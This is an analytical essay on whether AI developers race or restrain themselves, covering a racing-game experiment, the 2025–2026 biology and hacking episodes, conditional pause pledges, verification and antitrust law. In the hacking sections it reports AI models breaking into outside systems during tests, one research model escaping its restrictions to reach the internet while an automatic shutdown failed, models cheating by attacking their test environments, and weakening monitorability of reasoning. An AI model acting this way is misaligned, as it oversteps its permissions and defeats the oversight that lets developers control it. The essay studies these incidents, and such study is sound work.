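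The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose it about 56% of the time in both cases. They also expected participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task to predict their choices, but it did not. The researchers added the 10% maximum later, and participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time under it. These averages cover the 338 participants in the main regressions, from the second round onwards.

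The rules of the game suggest one reason why the higher risk had so little effect. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. A player who instead chose Unsafe once would win outright while adding little risk, for an expected payoff of about 103 points if the maximum risk was 60% and 99 if it was 90%. Real developers may face a similar temptation if each shortcut is only slightly dangerous but could decide who comes first.

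After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that participants responded to their opponents. In one analysis, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the argument in *Against racing to AGI* that racing provokes rivals to race. It also suggests that holding back first can encourage a rival to hold back, because participants were more likely to choose Safe if their opponent had just done so.

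The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead they were, so those who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. By contrast, the estimates suggest that participants who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. None of these patterns proves that one player's choice caused another's, because each choice also depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

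When rivals are level, a developer that holds back first might persuade its rival to do the same. But if the rival does not respond quickly, the developer falls behind and may feel pressure to take risks to catch up. First moves also seem to affect later ones. All pairs started level, and participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later. If developers respond with a burst of new releases when they all lose their inability arguments at once, they could therefore find it harder to slow down afterwards.

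Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which people tend to copy successful strategies. In their reference case, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's previous choice. Starting with Safe and then copying the opponent did best only at 90%. In this simplified race, holding back first worked best when the danger was very high and the developer was ready to race if its rival did.

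In the game, a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. If an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, a developer would gain less from its own caution than the players did, but more from any caution it inspired in its rivals.

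## What developers did when they could no longer claim inability

Developers lost their inability arguments for biological weapons in 2025 and for hacking in 2026, so their conduct can now be compared with the predictions. Optimists predict that developers in this position will slow down at about the same time, each encouraged by the others, while pessimists predict that they will release models at least as fast as before, with weaker safeguards than they would choose without rivals.

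Besides restraining itself or racing, a developer that can no longer claim its model is unable to do harm can still release the model by arguing that its safeguards would prevent the harm.

A developer's reasons for stopping matter as much as the dates when it stopped. A developer that stops to repair its own systems, and would have done so even without rivals, has restrained itself but has not coordinated with anyone.

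### Biology in 2025

Until about May 2025, the leading developers said their models had no dangerous capabilities in biology. By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. The table follows Stein-Perlman (2025), *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

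| Developer | Model | When it stopped claiming inability | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Claude Opus 4 | May | Classifiers that block dangerous answers, with published evidence that they were fairly robust | Claimed to stop most attackers, including organised criminals |
| **OpenAI** | ChatGPT Agent, then GPT-5 | July and August | Classifiers, with a published outline and some evidence | Claimed to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, without details |
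| **Google DeepMind** | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August | Classifiers, with almost no details | Claimed the second of five levels on a scale from RAND |
| **xAI** | Grok 4, released in July | August | Filters, with no explanation of how they worked | Claimed to stop motivated attackers other than states |

All four companies said only that their models might be dangerous. But their earlier claim of inability had also been weak. Stein-Perlman had argued before these announcements that the companies' test reports did not support it, and leading models outscored almost all expert virologists on questions about the experts' own specialties. The inability argument had probably failed some time before the companies gave it up, so the change that summer was partly in what they were willing to say.

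All four developers still released their models by late August, and xAI released Grok 4 a month before it announced that the model needed safeguards. Work on safeguards may have delayed some launches by a few weeks, which these dates would not show. But there is no sign that any developer stopped or waited to see whether the others would stop.

The developers had mostly replaced their inability arguments with other safety arguments, and they had added safeguards that their earlier models lacked. This counts against the simplest version of the pessimistic view. But they may still have been racing, because safeguards can improve yet remain weaker than those a developer would choose if it had no rivals.

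Stein-Perlman thought the models of 2025 needed the third level of security on RAND's scale, because criminals might steal a model and spread it widely. Real assurance, according to him, would require the fifth level, which is meant to withstand states. Yet he advised even a safety-focused company not to build fifth-level security alone, partly because less careful companies would be rushing ahead. Just before Anthropic had to meet its own security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude employees who had or could request access to certain systems. Stein-Perlman presumed the company could not have met the original version.

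### Permission to match a rival

All of the four developers except xAI had already written a version of the pessimists' argument into their policies. Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

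OpenAI's clause was stricter. The company could adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to say so publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If one developer's safeguards have a strength of 8 and its rival's a strength of 3, OpenAI's rule would let the first developer weaken its safeguards to just above 3. A rival with the same rule could not then weaken its own, because they would already be the weaker of the two. Without the condition, each developer could cite the other's latest cut as a reason for its next one. Even with it, the least careful developer could lead the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

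Developers could keep releasing models in 2025 partly because they could replace the inability argument fairly easily, by running the models on their own servers, blocking dangerous answers and trying to stop anyone from stealing the models. Stein-Perlman considered this much easier than protecting models from states, or preventing harm from a model that pursues its own goals. The hacking episode brought developers closer to these harder problems, because the models themselves took unauthorised actions.

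### Hacking in 2026

The next table gives the main events at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| **7 April** | Anthropic | Limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies |
| **9 June** | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| **12 June to 1 July** | Anthropic | Suspends both models because of US export controls |
| **July to August** | OpenAI | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks after a security incident |
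| **7 August** | OpenAI | Says it cannot rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its model Astra, and slows work on it |
| **14 August** | Anthropic | Says its safeguards make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary |
| **18 August** | OpenAI | Announces the two-week pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| **28 August** | OpenAI | Restarts the large run |
| **31 August** | Anthropic | Reveals that it paused some riskier training for several weeks |
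| **1 September** | OpenAI | Concludes that Astra is Critical, but that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| **3 September** | OpenAI | Begins releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| **25 September** | OpenAI | Announces a halt to training its most capable models, after an incident on 20 September |
| **1 October** | OpenAI | Resumes training |
| **23 October** | OpenAI | Announces that it has resumed |

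Developers lost their inability arguments less simultaneously for hacking than for biology. Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability four months before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI had been treating models as "High", one level below Critical, since February. Anthropic had set no formal threshold for hacking in 2025, so the two companies had no shared milestone.

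### Restricting who gets the model

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies, because it feared what others might do with the model. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. On the same day, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment covering how it monitored training and how well the model could keep secrets.

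Two days later, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a similarly small set of partners. OpenAI must have begun that work before Anthropic's announcement, so it was probably responding to the same danger and not just copying Anthropic. OpenAI released Astra in September, at first giving the most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with the restricted release of Mythos.

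The two companies had therefore settled on similar practices, letting defenders use a dangerous model before everyone else. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argued that advanced hacking ability would almost certainly spread around the world, and that democratic societies should use their temporary lead to build a lasting defence. By this reasoning, withholding a model from everyone wastes the lead, because nobody can use the model to find and repair flaws.

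Restricting a release is a form of restraint because the developer gives up some revenue, but it need not slow development. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that in August Anthropic disclosed a model stronger than Mythos 5 and planned to keep it for internal use only. The public was safer from misuse of that model, but Anthropic could still use it in its own work.

The US government tested the new safeguards argument in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the 9th and suspended both three days later to comply with export controls, according to a company notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed identified only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls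 on 30 June.

A single reported bypass can undermine a safeguards argument, whereas a model that truly lacks an ability remains safe however a user prompts it. Anthropic's reply also relied partly on the claim that its model was no worse, in this respect, than what people could already get elsewhere. Developers can make that argument more easily when their rivals' models are similarly capable. Losing their inability arguments at the same time may therefore give developers an excuse to carry on, since each can truthfully say that withholding its model would reduce the danger only slightly.

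### What OpenAI stopped, and why

In July, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its security. On 6 August, it separately concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the July incident. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Reports of the pause often conflate it with the Astra finding, which had a different cause.

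OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

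OpenAI was following a rule it had first published in 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's policy required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A capability milestone therefore led a developer to hold back, but it did so through the company's own policy, which OpenAI could follow without believing that anyone else would stop.

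OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the Hugging Face incident and the capability finding as reasons for the company's wider slowdown. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones and looked for stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. But the two-week pause followed that incident, and the capability finding would not by itself explain why OpenAI paused other models.

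The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced that the model might be Critical. In Gan's model of three evenly matched developers, holding back alone for a month lowers a developer's expected value by 2.75%. If that is roughly right, OpenAI lost little by slowing down.

### The safeguards argument for Astra

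In August, OpenAI had warned only that it could not rule out a dangerous capability. By September it had proof, reporting in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical and, in the same document, that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

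Some of the evidence for those safeguards was substantial. In tests where users tried to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

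A 91.5% refusal rate is not enough on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a persistent user would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore added classifiers, tighter limits on higher-risk accounts, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and could stop its work.

That last protection had weakened by launch. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's own documentation recorded a decline in how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning. A better-behaved model needs less monitoring, but a developer needs monitoring to check that it is better behaved.

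Seventeen days after the release, an internal research model got around its restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took two and a half more hours to end the run by hand. The procedure OpenAI had described in August required staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

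This suggests that OpenAI's safety work had not fully caught up when it restarted its large run in August. It does not prove that the public version of Astra was unsafe, because a different model was involved and research safeguards differ from those for customers. A developer that decides for itself when safety has caught up can sincerely believe it is pacing itself and still move too fast.

### The September halt

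OpenAI announced a much broader halt on 25 September. The halt covered training the company's most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved in the incident and planned to train a new one from scratch. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

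OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The halt had therefore lasted between 6 and 11 days, depending on how soon after the incident it began. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences and fixed several previously unknown flaws they found, which suggests that even a short halt can produce useful safety work.

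Three days before OpenAI resumed training, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI still described as something to build towards. The company could not yet meet that standard, so it resumed training with better safeguards but without the full safety case it thought such training should ultimately have.

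OpenAI waited 22 days to announce that it had resumed. A rival that stopped in September because OpenAI had, and that relied on public announcements, would have stayed stopped three weeks longer than OpenAI. That rival would then have good reason to ignore the next announcement of a pause.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic at first seemed less willing to pause than OpenAI. Four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles, but added that neither company was really stopping.

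Then, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that the company had paused its own riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also paused some tests of hacking ability after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Given the dates, the pause probably overlapped at least partly with OpenAI's, and Anthropic was probably already holding back some training when it said a wider pause was unnecessary.

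The two leading developers slowed some of their work at about the same time. They do not seem to have been responding to each other's pauses, because each revealed its own mostly after the fact. They did watch each other's accidents. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to investigate its own evaluations and made clear that it needed stronger barriers around its tests. This is the best evidence in either episode that one developer's candour made another more careful.

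Anthropic had made an earlier, less visible effort in the spring. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to work such as security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. One reason was that Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The optimists' mechanism might have had some effect if rivals had known how much Anthropic was giving up, but the company described much of this only at the end of August.

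Developers kept competing throughout. By the time Astra came out, Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, an update to its June model, and Google was offering Gemini 3.8 Flash. Futurum Group reports that Astra beat Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the comparisons OpenAI published. Anthropic considered a new release to counter Astra's momentum.

These releases are weak evidence that rivals took advantage of OpenAI's pause. Developers start work on a model long before they release it, so a model released during a two-week pause would probably have come out anyway. It would be stronger evidence if a rival had moved a launch forward or cut its safety tests short because OpenAI had paused.

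OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position because of the slowdown. About a week after Astra's launch, demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI might still have gained more by releasing Astra in August.

### Other reasons to slow down

Security failures were the main cause of the September halt and an important cause of the August slowdown, so both are weaker evidence of how developers act when they can no longer claim inability. A developer whose models break into other organisations' systems may face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, which gives it a reason to stop even if it doesn't care about the wider danger. A competitor whose systems are working normally lacks that reason.

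The US government pushed in both directions. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and by September lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. But according to Condon, President Trump told reporters that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because he wanted to keep its lead over China. OpenAI went ahead with its halt that week, so it was not simply doing what the White House wanted.

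A shortage of computing power may have made restraint easier. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) discusses the freeze on new ChatGPT Pro subscriptions alongside the company's talk of a voluntary slowdown. A developer that is short of chips loses less by pausing a training run if it can use some of that run's chips to serve customers. The shortage cannot explain the events of August, because it reportedly came from customers using Astra after its release. It could have made the September halt easier, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

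OpenAI also had to keep its staff. Several senior people in safety and ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Both companies were also preparing to go public, which could have encouraged either caution or speed, because investors would dislike both another scandal and a second-rate product.

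*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. The incidents are enough to explain most of what the companies did, but some people in the industry credited the pauses to a later public letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked for a way to slow AI development if necessary. The letter may have made it easier for each company to admit that it had paused.

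### How much two episodes can show

Developers kept releasing models both times they lost their inability arguments, but two cases are too few to show how often they would do so. Even if developers released models after only half of such losses, they would do so twice in a row a quarter of the time. The two cases are also not independent. They involved some of the same companies, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was applying the same principle it had applied to biology the year before.

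Both episodes also differ from the case optimists and pessimists disagree about, in which developers have no accepted argument to replace the one they lost. In biology and in hacking, each developer thought its safeguards were good enough to justify a release. The episodes show that developers will use a safeguards argument when they have one, even if outsiders find it incomplete, but they give much less evidence about what developers would do without one.

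The September halt comes closest to that situation. OpenAI had just seen its safeguards fail, could not immediately say that its research was safe, and stopped without waiting for its rivals. This is hard to reconcile with the strict pessimistic view, in which a developer level with its rivals never stops alone. But OpenAI expected to fix the problem quickly and resumed work within 11 days. A developer that did not know how to make its next model safe would have to consider stopping for months or years, with no date for resuming and with rivals that might be about to overtake it. Neither episode put any developer in that position.

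## What joint restraint would require: pledges, verification and antitrust law

A developer that had to stop for months or years, with no prospect of a safety argument, would want to know that its rivals were stopping too. In 2026 several developers said they would slow down, or would like to, if their rivals did too. To do this together, they would need terms that took effect for everyone at once, a way to check compliance, and some confidence that a court would not treat the arrangement as an illegal cartel.

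### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have made their own restraint conditional on their rivals' restraint. In their 2025 policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind left themselves room to weaken safeguards if rivals lacked comparable ones. Anthropic has since offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same.

Copying preserves whatever the developers are already doing. Suppose A and B review each other's conduct every month, and each then does what it believes the other has been doing. If both start out holding back, they continue to do so, and the same is true if both start out racing.

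Mistakes can move developers from restraint to racing, or back. Suppose each developer misreads restraint as racing in 5% of reviews, and racing as restraint in 1%. If both start out holding back, it will take about ten reviews, on average, before one wrongly concludes that the other is racing. In the long run each will hold back only a sixth of the time, even though neither meant to cheat. A developer that assumes the worst when the evidence is unclear will therefore tend to end up racing. If each raced only when two independent checks both showed its rival racing, they would hold back about 89% of the time, but they would miss actual racing in about 2% of reviews instead of 1%.

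When no developer can show that its models are safe, as in a synchronized loss, the effect of a pledge that depends on rivals' behavior also varies with its exact condition. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic will delay certain models if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it cannot. If every developer adopted this rule and none had a strong argument, none would have to delay, so the pledge would not stop them from racing. If they instead promised to delay unless a rival had already gone ahead without a strong argument, they would all begin by waiting.

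An offer to pause once others have paused also lets everyone wait for someone else to start. Developers could avoid this with a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed, as Bova and colleagues suggested for windfall clauses.

A binding agreement could also stop developers sooner than watching each other would. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where the hazard rises as firms advance, two firms that can see each other's progress clearly stop once the hazard reaches α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits. But when both advance together, each firm's profits grow at only α − β, because its rival's progress reduces them at rate β. An agreement that maximised their joint profits would therefore stop them at a hazard of α − β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, they would stop at a hazard of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

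### What developers offered in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. In 2026 the developers began to talk about pausing.

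At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but added, as Fudenberg and Koh quote him, that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Which payoff table applies depends on whether a developer would still stop if it were certain that everyone else had stopped. These answers do not show whether it would, because developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in both tables.

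Anthropic addressed that question in June, writing that if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". A developer in a coordination problem would do this, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to write it, since it would gain if its rivals believed it and stopped. The statement would be better evidence if Anthropic stood to lose something by going back on it.

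The company wrote that a meaningful pause would involve several well-resourced developers in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions and able to verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would adjudicate. The trigger could be developers losing an inability argument at the same time, but those with no replacement argument would struggle to specify what should end the pause.

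The next statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July and had more than 1,200 signatures from employees of leading developers by the following day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option.

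Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and that month Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all publicly supported some kind of coordinated slowdown. In November OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability.

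By the end of the year, the leaders of most of the main American developers had said publicly that they wanted to slow down together. That should make each more confident that the others are willing, which they need in order to coordinate. But a senior employee's signature does not bind a company. Zhao signed in July, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown in September.

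### Who would profit from a slowdown

Critics have good reason to be suspicious when the largest companies in an industry ask to slow down together. A firm with customers can withstand a pause much more easily than a newcomer that needs a better model to attract them. Felstead favours some legal room for safety agreements, but he warns that without careful conditions they could become cover for ordinary collusion in an already concentrated industry.

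*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives this suspicion some support. In its model, the common rule that slows every developer maximises their joint profits. By the model's payoff formula, the rule more than triples each developer's expected payoff if racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and raises it by about a fifth if the risk is 25%. Developers could therefore want such a rule out of self-interest alone.

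The gain in Gan's model, however, comes from surviving, not from charging customers more. The model contains no prices, so it can't rule out that developers would use a slowdown to raise them. Under the rule, developers also move computing power from research to serving customers, who would get more of today's AI but wait longer for better AI.

The design of a slowdown affects how much it protects incumbents. If every developer froze where it stood, the leaders would keep their lead during the freeze. If developers instead agreed to a fixed limit on capability, smaller companies could catch up while the leaders waited. Leaders that accepted such a limit would be risking their lead, which would make their concern about safety easier to believe.

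### What developers would have to verify

Inspectors would first have to find out which training runs a developer had under way, including reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and which unreleased models it was using in its own research.

Computing power seems easier to check, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. But developers use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and make models more capable, so an inspector who knew how many chips a company had would still not know what it was using them for.

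Strict limits are especially vulnerable to secret cheating. The common rule in Gan's main example lets each of three developers use only 0.06% of its computing power for capability research. If one secretly uses an extra 1% of its computing power and the others never notice, the model's formulas imply that it finishes about two years early and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 75%. Under the milder rule that delays everyone by at most a year, each developer may use 7.7%. An extra 1% then brings completion forward by less than a month and raises the chance of winning only to about 35%. A moderate limit leaves far more danger, but developers could enforce it with much cruder inspections.

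Cheating would also become more rewarding the longer a pause lasted. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months whether or not developers use it for research. After a year's pause, developers would have four times as much computing power and, under the model's assumptions, could do research twice as fast using the same share of it. A long pause would therefore need either a limit on new chips or detection that became faster over time.

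Governments have inspected weapons for decades, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Two rivals could therefore inspect the same model and disagree about how capable it is.

Little of this checking is possible today. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models but did not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The framework for those reviews is confidential, and in September a coalition of policy advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release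 information about it. Even if officials learn a good deal about each developer from the reviews, developers learn almost nothing that would help them decide whether to trust their rivals.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed would be more useful if the companies let them confirm to rivals that a training run had stopped. Developers can report only what they know. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan. Until then, OpenAI could not have reported its models' role.

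### Why a pause might be illegal

Even if developers solved all these problems and signed an agreement, they might be breaking the law in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. One of these is an agreement between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement of this kind, because developers would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

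Felstead shows how the legal danger varies with the design, using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme comes in several versions:

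- **Voluntary pausing:** each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- **A shared auditor:** each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output.
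- **A formal agreement:** developers promise one another to pause. This risks *per se* condemnation.

Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Antitrust risk is lowest when each developer stops at a public milestone because it expects the others to, without any promise between them. So if the simultaneous loss of inability arguments could work as a focal point on its own, developers would avoid most of the legal problem.

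Developers might still face legal trouble for talking about restraint. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The allegation is unproven. But such public statements could lead developers to expect restraint from one another, and executives who have to defend them in court may stop making them.

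A safety defence might not succeed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company would still risk years of litigation, triple the plaintiffs' losses in damages, and suits by state attorneys general that federal officials could not prevent.

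Legal risk of this kind can undo a coordination problem that developers would otherwise solve. In the coordination table, suppose that a joint pause carries an expected legal cost of ℓ for each developer, so that mutual restraint pays 4 − ℓ. The confidence in its rival that a developer needs before it holds back then rises from two-thirds to

2/(3 − ℓ)

At ℓ = 0.5 this is 80%. At ℓ = 1, a developer gains no more from mutual restraint than from racing while the others hold back, and above that the law creates a prisoner's dilemma for the developers.

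This is the best argument for an antitrust waiver. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow one covering safety talks, according to the Associated Press, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for it. Altman is right about much of that work, since companies can share test methods or report accidents without limiting output. But an agreement on when to stop training could limit output, so it carries a real legal risk.

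The argument against a waiver is that competitors who may legally discuss when to release products can easily move on to prices and customers. A waiver also removes the penalty for pausing together without giving anyone a new reason to pause. Felstead opposes a general exemption and would prefer guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

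He thought the cleanest solution was a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. The law would also bind a developer that did not believe in the danger, but he thought it unlikely to pass soon. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

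### The White House Accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued, President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

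Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what the companies accepted. Each should have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
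3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties or legal force, though they left open the possibility of turning these measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks was already treating it as a success, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

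The accord does not limit how fast developers may advance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates what it could still achieve by making companies spend more on safety. In the table, every developer puts the stated share of its computing power into safety research.

| Safety research | Capability research when racing | Risk of catastrophe when racing | Risk under a common rule on speed |
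|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| **10%** | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| **25%** | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Spending five times as much on safety cuts the risk by a worthwhile 21 percentage points, but developers respond by racing harder. The last row exaggerates this response. Safety and capability research there use all the computing power and leave none for customers, which is possible only because the model leaves out customer revenue. Gan also cannot measure how well the audits would work.

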